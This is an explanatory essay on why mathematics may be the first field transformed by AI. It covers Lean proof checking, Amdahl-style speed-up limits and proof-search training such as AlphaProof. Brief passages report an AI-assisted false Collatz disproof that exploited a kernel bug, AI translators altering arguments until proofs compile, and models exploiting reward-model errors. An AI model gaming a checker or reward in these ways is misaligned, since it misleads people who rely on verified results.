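# Mathematics as the research field with the fewest physical constraints on AI

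## What a machine-checked proof is, and what counts as a physical constraint

Automated research is research in which AI systems do work that scientists have done, such as proposing ideas, testing them and checking the results. Mathematics is a natural candidate for the first field to be transformed by it, because a mathematical result is an argument, which a computer can search for and check without using a laboratory, running a clinical trial or waiting for a physical reaction. According to a chronology by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the proof-checking software Lean, in September 2026 alone Anthropic announced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra helped to establish that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186. The significance of such announcements depends on exactly what the machine has checked.

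### One theorem in prose and in code

If n is an even whole number, then mn is even for every whole number m. This theorem can be proved in two sentences. Since n is even, n = k + k for some whole number k. Then mn = m(k + k) = mk + mk, which is a whole number added to itself, so mn is even.

Anyone who remembers school algebra will accept this and supply what the text omits, such as the rule for multiplying out a bracket. Proofs in research journals work the same way. The author writes enough to convince a trained reader, who fills in the gaps. In a long paper, some of those gaps hide mistakes.

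A *formal proof* spells out every step in a language exact enough for a program to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says the checking must be exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but there are so many steps that in practice it takes a computer. *Proof assistants* are programs for writing and checking such proofs. Well-known ones include Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (until recently Coq). Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013 while at Microsoft, is now the most popular among mathematicians.

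In Lean, the theorem and its proof look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem product_even (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

- `import Mathlib` loads Lean's shared library, which contains the definition of `Even`: a number is even if it equals some number added to itself.
- The `theorem` line gives the result a name and states it. The symbol `ℕ` makes m and n natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), `h` is a label for the assumption that n is even, and the conclusion stands after the colon. The words `:= by` open the proof.
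- `obtain` unpacks the assumption into a number k and a fact, labelled `hk`, that n = k + k.
- `use m * k` proposes mk as the number that, added to itself, gives mn. What remains is to show that mn = mk + mk.
- `rw [hk]` rewrites n as k + k, so that the goal becomes m(k + k) = mk + mk.
- `ring` proves that equation by the ordinary laws of algebra, and no goal is left.

If someone changes only the conclusion to `Even (m + n)`, the proof fails, as it should, because the new statement is false when m = 1 and n = 2.

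The code here is barely longer than the prose, which is not typical. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how Terence Tao, one of the most prominent living mathematicians, first tried to formalize a short paper in 2023. He expected the ten pages to take about a week, but they took nearly a month. The hard parts of the argument were easy to formalize. He had trouble with remarks that a human reader passes over, such as that three numbers each greater than 1 add up to at least 3, and with having to specify each time whether "3" meant a natural number or a real number.

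### Inside the proof assistant

The commands in the proof above (`obtain`, `use`, `rw`, `ring`) are *tactics*, small programs that each build a piece of the proof. Some carry out many steps that the reader doesn't see, but no tactic has to be reliable, because tactics only assemble a long, fully explicit proof and hand it to the *kernel*, the small program that accepts or rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery for constructing and checking expressions in Lean's logical language. A faulty tactic, or an AI system that guesses, can waste time, but a false theorem would still have to get past the kernel.

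*Mathlib*, the library in the first line, lets anyone cite a theorem it contains instead of proving it again from the axioms. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl began it in 2017, and Hales reports that it has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, from over 700 contributors. People decide what goes in. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept a contribution.

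Every chain of citations ends in the rules of Lean's logic and in *axioms*, statements assumed without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. The first treats logically equivalent statements as equal, the second allows one to pick an element from any collection known not to be empty, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal after grouping them into classes. Users can add more, but a false axiom can make false statements provable. Lean FRO's *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean manual, gives a two-line example. The first line declares a falsehood as an axiom, and the second derives 2 = 5 from it. The kernel accepts the proof because 2 = 5 does follow from the axiom.

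The placeholder `sorry` also works by adding an axiom, one that stands in for any missing proof. If `sorry` replaces `ring` in the proof above, Lean still compiles the file but gives a warning. Mathematicians use `sorry` to plan long arguments, stating every intermediate claim before proving any of them. A theorem can therefore look finished while a result it cites is still unproved. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one added by any `sorry` in the results it cites.

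Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a stricter procedure for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A person first writes the statement in a separate file, with `sorry` where the proof should go. A tool called comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. In its strictest mode, it runs several independently written kernels.

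### What acceptance by the kernel establishes

A machine-checked proof shows that a formal statement follows from a given set of axioms and definitions. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, distinguishes this from whether the statement captures the intended mathematics, whether the result is new, and whether it is significant.

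Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b, c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a one-line Lean version that looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it could pass. Mistakes that make a statement trivially true are more dangerous, because a proof does pass. An accepted proof also doesn't show that the written argument it came from is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI system translating a paper into Lean can alter the argument until it compiles.

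The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or important. Mathlib already includes the theorem about even numbers, but the kernel still accepts another proof of it. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes that journals evaluate every paper for both correctness and interest. Lean can verify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but this establishes only that the statement is correct.

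Even the narrow guarantee holds only if the kernel is sound, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance and free of `sorry`, which passed Lean's kernel by exploiting a missing check. It also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug there. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) reports that his team had a fix out an hour after receiving a minimal example of the fault. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for that fix, adds that the exploit worked even against comparator.

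Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker has caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel let through, and the Collatz case was not one. De Moura replies in effect that fooling both programs took two distinct bugs, and that nanoda's had already been fixed. Paulson is right about the track record, but a second kernel does make cheating harder. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October Lean came with four additional kernels, which makes it harder still. Anthropic's Claude, under close human supervision, wrote a proof that one of them is consistent, assuming that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. A kernel bug is also easier to deal with than a wrong statement. Once the bug is fixed, anyone can run the old proofs again, whereas a wrong statement stays wrong until a person reads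 it and notices.

### Where research touches the physical world

Checking is only one part of research. Jiang and colleagues describe mathematical research as choosing questions, developing definitions and conjectures, finding arguments, and communicating results that others can assess and build on. Research in other fields follows much the same cycle, with an added step for tests. The table shows where each step has to wait for something physical.

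| Step | Mathematics | Drug development | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No | Rarely, though the choice draws on data from patients | No |
| Proposing an answer | No | In part: a chemist can design a molecule on a computer, but someone has to make it | No |
| Testing it | No, apart from computing | Yes: in cells, in animals, then in people | Only if the program runs a physical device or its value depends on how users behave over time |
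| Checking it | No, apart from computing | Yes, where a second laboratory repeats the experiment | Mostly no |
| Having others absorb it | No | Yes: manufacture, supply, treatment | Little |

Testing an answer means trying it on particular cases, while checking means going through the finished work for errors. The two are very different in mathematics. When Kumar's false disproof appeared, computers had run the Collatz procedure on an enormous range of starting numbers without finding an exception, but the conjecture was still unproved.

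A *physical constraint* is a step of research that more thinking cannot shorten, because matter, organisms or machines set how long it takes. A trial that tests whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years lasts at least five years. Better ideas may reduce the number of trials a company needs, but they don't shorten the five years of follow-up.

A step can be very slow without being a physical constraint. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years by Hales's estimate and came to some 500,000 lines. All of that work was reasoning and typing. Anthropic's system generated the 13 million lines of its Fermat proof in 11 days.

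The history of one recent theorem shows that delays in mathematics consist of lacking ideas and organising people. A conjecture of the computer scientist Katalin Marton, with roots in the 1960s, holds roughly that a set of numbers with unusually few distinct pairwise sums must have a regular structure. Tao, Ben Green and Timothy Gowers made some headway on a refined version in the early 2000s, then were stuck for about twenty years for lack of an idea. In 2023 they proved it with Freddie Manners, who brought in methods from probability theory. They posted the proof on November 9, and four days later Tao opened a project to formalize it. Organising people took up the next few weeks, and by the end of the month, Hartnett recounts, there were nearly more volunteers than tasks.

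Computing is hard to classify, since computers are machines and the table twice makes an exception for them. To compile Anthropic's Fermat proof, Buzzard needed temporary use of a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura warns that the present way of running external kernels will not scale to the billion-line libraries that some people now propose. These limits are real, but thought can reduce them by producing faster programs. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public comparison of checking programs, the official kernel re-checked all of Mathlib in 33.7 minutes, while the fastest rival took 63 seconds. Mathematics therefore has few physical constraints, and they are mostly a need for hardware that AI research in any other field shares.

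Human attention limits mathematics too, and much more tightly. Someone has to put mathematics into a form that a machine can check and decide which problems are worth solving. More or better thinking, by people or AI systems, can speed up both tasks, so neither is a physical constraint. The case for mathematics coming first depends largely on whether AI systems can do these tasks well.

### Three meanings of "first transformed"

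Mathematics would be *first in results* if specialists recognised AI-made theorems as major before AI made comparable discoveries in other fields. A handful of proofs could be enough, though credit is often hard to divide between AI and mathematicians. GPT-6 Astra, for example, "helped" with the bound on prime gaps. The lack of physical constraints matters a great deal here, since nothing outside the computer delays the result.

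Being *first in daily work* depends on how most people in the field spend their time, so no single theorem can show it. AI could solve famous problems while most mathematicians still taught, wrote and refereed much as before. Programmers could also hand most of their coding to AI without any landmark discovery in computer science. Habits and incentives matter more than laboratories for changing daily work. Kontorovich compares Lean with LaTeX, the typesetting program that was unpopular at first and is now standard throughout mathematics, and expects Lean to become as common within a few generations.

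The most demanding sense is *first in autonomy*, in which a field runs without human researchers. AI systems would have to do all the research, including choosing questions and absorbing results into later work. A kernel only checks proofs, and its check establishes the intended theorem only if someone has stated it correctly. It is also unclear what it would mean to absorb results if only AI systems read them. These systems might build on one another's theorems indefinitely while no person understood them, and mathematicians who value proofs for the understanding they give could reasonably deny that this was still their field.

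## The argument that mathematics should come first

AI can speed up thinking, but it cannot make cells grow faster. Fields that consist mostly of thinking should therefore gain the most from it, and mathematics looks like the clearest case. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, contrast it with experimental science, where prototype "AI scientists" still have to wait for cultures to grow and reactions to finish. In full, the argument runs like this:

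1. The steps that nobody can speed up limit how fast a research project can go.
2. No step in mathematics requires anyone to move matter.
3. Checking a formal proof is cheap and reliable compared with finding one.
4. AI makes the finding abundant.
5. So mathematics should speed up earliest, and by the most.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks what would limit research if intelligence were plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for an animal experiment to finish may gain nothing from more ideas. Amodei lists five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics. Most of these barely constrain mathematics. Tables of prime numbers contain no measurement error, and proving a lemma requires no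 ethical approval. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold called mathematics "the part of physics where experiments are cheap", a remark Yang-Hui He (2026) repeats in *Calabi-Yau at 50*.

The point about checking comes mostly from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

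Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the best route to machines that reason better than people was to build a superhuman mathematician first. He proposed doing this through autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into machine-checkable form. Very little mathematics existed in that form, so a system that could translate the rest would gain an enormous amount of training material. As it got better at proving things, it could also fill larger gaps in the arguments it was translating. Szegedy expected mathematicians to move from solving puzzles to posing questions. Among the forecast's critics, Silicon Reckoner questions in *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* whether there is a single human level for a machine to reach. This is a fair objection, since mathematicians do more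 than find proofs.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes closest to concluding that mathematics should come first. It accepts that experiments and equipment will slow many fields, but notes that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, a century's worth of development could fit into a decade as long as mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy biology moved fast enough. This places mathematics among the fastest fields, but not ahead of computer science.

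### The speed-up formula

Suppose a project takes one unit of time. A share p of that time cannot shrink, and AI makes the rest s times faster. The project now takes p + (1 − p)/s, so the overall speed-up is

S = 1/(p + (1 − p)/s)

As s grows, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and S approaches 1/p, which it cannot exceed however much intelligence is added.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. It originally gave the speed-up of a program on many processors when the processors can share only part of the work (*Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, 2026). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to AI agents, treating human judgment as the part of the work that the agents cannot share.

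Two hypothetical projects would each take 100 weeks without AI. In the laboratory project, 50 of those weeks are spent waiting for cells and animals (p = 0.5). In the proof project, only one week cannot be accelerated (p = 0.01).

| Speed-up of the rest (s) | Laboratory project | Proof project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times faster (75 weeks) | 2.0 times faster (50.5 weeks) |
| 10 | 1.8 times (55 weeks) | 9.2 times (10.9 weeks) |
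| 100 | 1.98 times (50.5 weeks) | 50 times (2 weeks) |
| 1,000 | just under 2 times (50.05 weeks) | 91 times (1.1 weeks) |
| Ceiling | 2 times (50 weeks) | 100 times (1 week) |

When AI doubles the speed of thinking, the two projects differ little, but the difference grows as AI gets stronger. Raising s from 100 to 1,000 shortens the laboratory project by less than half a week, but it nearly halves the time the proof project still takes.

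The result depends heavily on p, which varies greatly between real laboratory projects. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) model a 36-month project in which biology fixes only 3 months, so the project can be sped up by at most a factor of 12. In their most optimistic scenario, the project takes 3.6 months, and the fixed share of the total rises from 8% to 83%. At the other extreme, Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, considers a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. If AI speeds up only those steps, even by a factor of 100, the project takes about 5% less time.

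The value of 0.01 for the proof project is harder to defend, because it leaves almost no time for people to read the proof. If experts spend 10 of the 100 weeks working through the argument, and AI cannot speed them up, p rises to 0.11 and the ceiling falls from 100 to about 9. People must read the laboratory's results too, and the same 10 weeks lower its ceiling from 2 to about 1.7. Mathematics still has the higher ceiling, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of 50 to about 5.5.

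It could shrink further. The formula holds only if the split between the two kinds of work stays fixed, and AI may change it by producing proofs that are longer or stranger than the ones people write. If reading takes 50 weeks instead of 10, then even with s = 100 the proof project lasts almost 52 weeks, no faster than a laboratory project with no reading time. He expects a committee to need more than a year to check the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, although a formal version already exists.

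Whether those weeks belong in p depends on what mathematicians will accept. If they are willing to use a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, most of the reading can happen later or not at all. But Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the goal of mathematics is to understand, so people need to stay involved. On that view, the research isn't finished until people have done the reading.

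### Ways around the slow steps

The value of p for laboratories can also change. Amodei expects intelligence to provide ways around many obstacles over time, such as tests on cells in a dish that replace experiments on live animals. Forethought adds that researchers could learn more from old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and plan the rest far more carefully than is practical today. If the hypothetical laboratory replaced 40 of its 50 weeks of waiting with fast simulation, its ceiling would rise from 2 to 10.

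These substitutes have limits. As Amodei says of particle physics, theorists have plenty of ideas but lack the data to choose between them, and a simulation built on one of those theories can't supply that data. Still, the substitutes count against part of the conclusion because they give other fields a way to catch up, so mathematics could move first and later lose much of its lead.

A field can also run slow projects side by side. The formula measures how long one project takes, but a hundred five-year trials that start together produce a hundred results after five years. Amodei thinks many of the most important discoveries in biology are independent enough for this to work. Running more trials at once takes money, patients and laboratory space, whereas a second proof attempt takes only more computing.

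### Chips, storage and electricity

Taken literally, the claim that mathematics requires no one to move matter is false, because people have to build the chips and the power stations. Storage can matter too. Szegedy mentions a 200-terabyte computer proof of a problem about colouring whole numbers. The physical limits Amodei lists include the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information and the number of transistors that fit on a chip.

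The supply of chips is a more immediate limit than the laws of physics. According to He, AI companies use a growing share of their computing power to answer questions, not only to train models. A model does better on a hard problem if it can work on it for longer. If a search needs ten times the chips a company has, the company must wait ten times as long or build more data centres, and construction is a physical constraint.

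Since AI research in other fields needs the same hardware, though, the premise is still good enough for comparing mathematics with them.

### Proof search has no time limit

Automatic checking makes a very simple method of discovery possible. A computer can list every possible text in order of length and check each one until it reaches a proof of the theorem. This method will find a proof if one exists, but otherwise the computer will run forever. While it is running, nobody watching can tell whether it will eventually find a proof.

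No cleverer method removes this problem entirely. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. This property, called *undecidability*, rules out any general time limit on the search. Suppose a program could take any statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. A computer could then check every text up to that length and, if none was a proof, conclude that no proof exists. That would decide every case, which Church and Turing proved impossible, so no such program can exist.

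Kurt Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms, and those axioms are strong enough for arithmetic, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from them. A search for a proof or disproof of such a statement would never end.

The undecidability theorems rule out a method for settling every mathematical statement, but they don't show that any particular open problem is out of reach. They apply to people as much as to computers, and people have still proved a great deal. The mathematician Minhyong Kim has remarked that working mathematicians hardly ever worry about Gödel. Undecidability therefore gives no reason to expect AI to do worse than mathematicians have done.

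The amount of computation needed is a bigger practical difficulty. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of just 100 symbols, far more than any computer could try. Short proofs can be hard to find even though they are quick to check. The "P versus NP" question is, roughly, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check also has a quick way to find them. Cook (2024) summarises it in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Computer scientists have mostly expected the answer to be no. But a "no" would only mean that every quick method fails on some of these problems, which need not be the ones that mathematicians care about.

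In practice, success depends on how well AI systems guess where to look, and they have improved at this very quickly. In May 2026, Castelvecchi reported that existing models could produce proofs of three or four pages at most. By August, according to He, an internal version of Claude had written a paper of about 120 pages that settled an 80-year-old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere.

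However, nobody can schedule such results, whereas a company that starts a five-year drug trial knows roughly when it will end. In July 2026 Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps and their inverses, in three or more dimensions. Mathematicians then turned to the two-dimensional case. In November, He, who had spent a month on it with the help of chatbots, reported that neither people nor AI had found a proof or a counterexample. AI has made attempts abundant, but how many solutions follow depends on the problems. A small p doesn't help if the part of the project that AI can accelerate never ends.

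### What a cheap check covers

Someone still has to write the statement whose proof the kernel checks, and Liang's model counts this as a separate kind of effort. Automatic verification can reduce the effort of checking to almost nothing, but not the effort of specifying what is wanted. If a task consists of E decisions and the AI system cannot predict what the person wants in a share ν of them, the person has to make about νE of them. With ν = 0.02, that is about 200 decisions for a task of 10,000 and 400 for a task twice as large.

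This is probably too pessimistic for mathematics. Liang treats the decisions as roughly independent, but acknowledges that one high-level choice can settle many smaller ones. Mathematical definitions do this. Once a library contains the right definition of a prime number, its users don't have to specify what a prime is again. Specification takes the most work in new areas, where the library lacks the definitions and a mistake in one of them can spoil everything built on it.

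AI can do some of the specifying, but then someone has to check the translation. In 2022 Wu, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that a language model perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems into formal statements. Systems have become far better since, but mistranslation is still a problem. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026), by the head of an AI mathematics programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, list four challenges for large-scale autoformalization, the first of which is whether the formal version matches the original. Szegedy had warned that a system might train on its own mistranslations and get steadily worse.

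Automated checking also helps only if people use it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems without putting all of them into Lean. In He's account, mathematicians found that the papers ranged from work worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to claims that were wrong. Human readers had to judge the papers that had no formal version.

A proof checker also does not choose the problem. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such steps weak links, because growth stays slow until most of them have been automated. Choosing the question is a weak link in mathematics.

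### Easy progress and valuable progress

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that someone will pay to speed up mathematics. The formula shows only how much faster a field could go. Forethought expects AI researchers to work wherever returns are highest. Amodei's essay begins with biology because progress there could most directly improve people's lives. A company might reasonably choose to halve the time it takes to develop a cancer drug rather than prove theorems a hundred times faster.

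This is a good objection to the argument in general, but so far it has not applied to mathematics, where AI companies have put in a lot of effort. He thinks they are less interested in theorems than in selling products whose answers customers can trust, and mathematics is the cleanest test of whether a machine is right. That demand may not last. Once most models pass the tests, another success in mathematics will do less to sell any one of them, and companies could move their money to fields with larger rewards.

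The proof project in the table above has a large advantage only when s is large, so mathematics will speed up first only if AI gets good at it early. The physical limits on laboratory work don't guarantee that, since an AI system could have been excellent at planning experiments and hopeless at algebra.

### Other explanations for the early success

Three other explanations could account for AI's early success in mathematics, and each would make the lack of physical constraints less important.

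One explanation for AI's success in mathematics is that companies chose the field as a showcase and tried harder there. Some of the field's apparent advantage must come from this. Mathematicians had also prepared convenient targets, such as Thomas Bloom's collection of some 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. Such lists partly explain the large number of AI results in combinatorics and number theory, according to He. Nor are all the people who promote AI in mathematics neutral, since a co-author of the article by Burtsev and colleagues works at Google DeepMind. Yet effort alone doesn't produce correct proofs of old conjectures, and if companies picked mathematics because they could check the answers, this explanation also depends on answers being easy to check.

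Another possibility is that AI systems do well at mathematics because mathematicians have written so much down. Castelvecchi reports that models were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. A mathematics paper contains the whole argument, at least in outline. Published biology is a less complete record of the work behind it. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that it often lacks negative results and details of how the data were collected. The written record probably explains much of the breadth of the models' knowledge, but it doesn't fully explain how they use that knowledge. In one of the Erdős problems that AI solved in 2026, the model used an approach that surprised specialists, who had been relying on probability theory.

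Clean rewards are the strongest of the three explanations. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts if a program can mark each one right or wrong within seconds, and formal proofs are ideal for this. Wei thinks fast iteration also explains why progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical world. This explanation overlaps with the one based on physical constraints, because researchers who have to wait for experiments cannot mark attempts quickly. But the two lead to different predictions about fields such as philosophy, which has no laboratories and no proof checker. Philosophy should be changing as fast as mathematics if physical constraints are what matter, but more slowly if rewards matter more.

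Mathematics itself offers a similar comparison, because proposing a good conjecture takes no more equipment than proving one. In June 2026 Burtsev and colleagues wrote that most AI-generated conjectures were trivial, already known or false. Their co-author He said in November that events had already made much of that article outdated, but that he still knew of no major conjecture that AI had produced without human steering and that was interesting enough for mathematicians to start working on it. Over the same months AI settled several famous problems. A difference in rewards, not in physical constraints, can explain this gap, because a program can mark a proof right or wrong but has no comparable test for whether a question is worth asking.

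## How proof checkers train and steer AI systems

A program that can tell valid proofs from invalid ones can also help an AI system learn to write valid ones. The method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and a score, called the *reward*, determines which attempts it becomes more likely to repeat. A *verifiable reward* is one that comes from an automatic check, such as a kernel accepting a proof. One round of training on formal proofs goes like this:

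1. The training program picks a formal statement.
2. The model writes a batch of candidate proofs, say 64. They differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
3. Lean compiles the candidates, and the kernel accepts or rejects each one. Suppose it accepts three.
4. Those three proofs earn a reward of 1, and the other 61 earn 0.
5. The training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write text like the three accepted proofs and less likely to write text like the rest.
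6. The program repeats this with other statements, moving to harder ones as the model improves.

Besides the three proofs themselves, the model learns steps it can reuse in other proofs. On the theorem about even numbers, most accepted candidates would unpack the assumption about n before proposing a number, and the same step works for thousands of other theorems. In a simpler version of this training, called *expert iteration*, developers discard the failures and train the model on the accepted proofs as if people had written them.

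For tasks without an automatic check, developers often train a second model to predict how people would rate an answer. The first model can learn to exploit the second one's mistakes, whereas a proof checker's kernel is much harder to exploit. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) traces the problem with these rating models through earlier research.

But the kernel's reward is all or nothing. A proof with one bad line gets zero, just as nonsense does, and if all 64 candidates fail, the model has no success to learn from. Jiang and colleagues describe a remedy that uses Lean's feedback on individual tactics to reward the valid steps and mark the first mistake. Another remedy is to train on statements that the model can prove some of the time, which requires an enormous supply of statements at every level of difficulty.

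### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof shows how developers can create that supply. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *Nature* published its design in November 2025.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the team trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and ran it on about a million problems. This was meant to ease the shortage of formal mathematics that Szegedy had described. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the *Nature* paper, puts the number of formal statements at 80 million. If both figures describe the same collection, each problem yielded an average of about 80 formal versions.

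The translator only had to produce statements, because AlphaProof would look for the proofs itself. The translations didn't have to be faithful, because AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement. If a translation drops a condition and becomes false, AlphaProof can still learn by disproving it. Szegedy's warning about systems that train on their own mistranslations applies to the translator, but a prover can learn from any nontrivial statement, even one that doesn't match the original problem.

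AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, the DeepMind algorithm that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The remaining goals are like a position in chess, and a tactic is like a move. In the proof about even numbers, `use m * k` is a good move because it leaves an equation that follows from the assumption. The move `use m + k` is also legal, but it leaves an equation that is false in general, so no later move can complete the proof. AlphaProof learns which tactics to suggest and how promising each position is, then explores a tree of positions, concentrating on the most promising branches. It trains on the proofs it finds, so it suggests better tactics in later searches.

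People translated the olympiad problems by hand. A mistranslation would have done little harm in training, but in the contest it would have meant solving the wrong problem. AlphaProof continued to train during the contest. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, there is nothing to reward, so the system generated variations of the problem and trained on the ones it could prove until it found a full solution. Rute (2024), on the Lean community's forum, relays examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as restricting a statement to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. A proof of a restricted case may already contain the main idea of the full proof, and each success makes the model more likely to try that kind of argument.

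The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over others, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Training afresh for a single problem takes a lot of computing. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaProof as one tool within a larger DeepMind system in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, but they left this training off and used the computing for a general-purpose model instead.

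### Why thousands of failures can be affordable

Suppose a model has a chance q of writing a correct proof each time it tries, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − q, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that succeeds only once in a thousand tries (q = 0.001) sounds useless, but its chances improve quickly:

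| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one correct proof |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This helps only if something can identify a correct attempt. About five of the 5,000 attempts will be correct, and a mathematician who spent an hour on each would need more than two years of full-time work to read them all. The kernel can check them all without a human reader.

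The checker also has to be extremely reliable. If it wrongly accepted 1% of bad proofs, it would pass about 50 of the 4,995 failures along with the five successes, so about ten in eleven accepted proofs would be wrong. Training on the accepted proofs would then mostly teach the model to make mistakes.

Sampling finds proofs to train on, and training makes later samples more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a probability q = 0.001 of producing a valid proof, a batch of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing at least one to learn from. If practice on easier statements raises q to 0.01, that chance rises to 47%. The order of difficulty therefore matters a great deal, and training on variations of a hard problem can be worth the computing it uses.

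Repeated sampling doesn't help a model that never has the right idea, because q, its chance of finding a proof in one attempt, is then zero. If q is small, sampling may take too many attempts to be practical. In *MechMath*, Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave three models 32 attempts at each of the twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, an exam for undergraduates, and none solved any. If q had been 10% on a given problem, 32 attempts would have produced a proof 97% of the time, so q was probably well below 10% on most of the problems. But 32 failures aren't enough to tell whether q is 0.1% or zero.

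Problems also vary widely in difficulty. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, ran general-purpose models on open conjectures about whole-number sequences and found that each tenfold increase in spending per conjecture raised the share solved by about ten percentage points. This is a much slower rise than in the table, where a fiftyfold increase in attempts raises the chance of success from 9.5% to 99%. Spending more on one long attempt isn't quite the same as making more independent attempts, but the likely explanation is that q varies by many orders of magnitude between conjectures. Each tenfold increase in spending then brings only another small group within reach.

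### Repairing a proof from its error messages

AlphaProof runs Lean after every tactic. Many other provers generate the whole proof and check only at the end whether it compiles. This is faster, but wasteful when a long proof has to be thrown away because of one bad line.

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a model that uses Lean's error messages to correct its failed proofs, then compiles them again. The messages show where a proof failed and often why, such as an unsolved goal or a natural number where a real number is required. *Compile to Compress* (2026) points out that very different proofs can fail with the same message and need a similar correction, so a model can learn a repair on one theorem and use it on another.

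The gain from repair can be modest. According to *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), it raised Goedel-Prover-V2's score on a standard set of competition problems from 88.1% to 90.4%, which removed about a fifth of its failures. On longer proofs, repair can fail completely. Qiu and colleagues report that Lean may return hundreds of errors at once and that fixing one may create others. The record of old attempts also grows until the model loses track of what remains.

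### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A prover can avoid this by dividing the theorem into *lemmas*, smaller results that together imply it. It can write `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof and fill in the proofs later.

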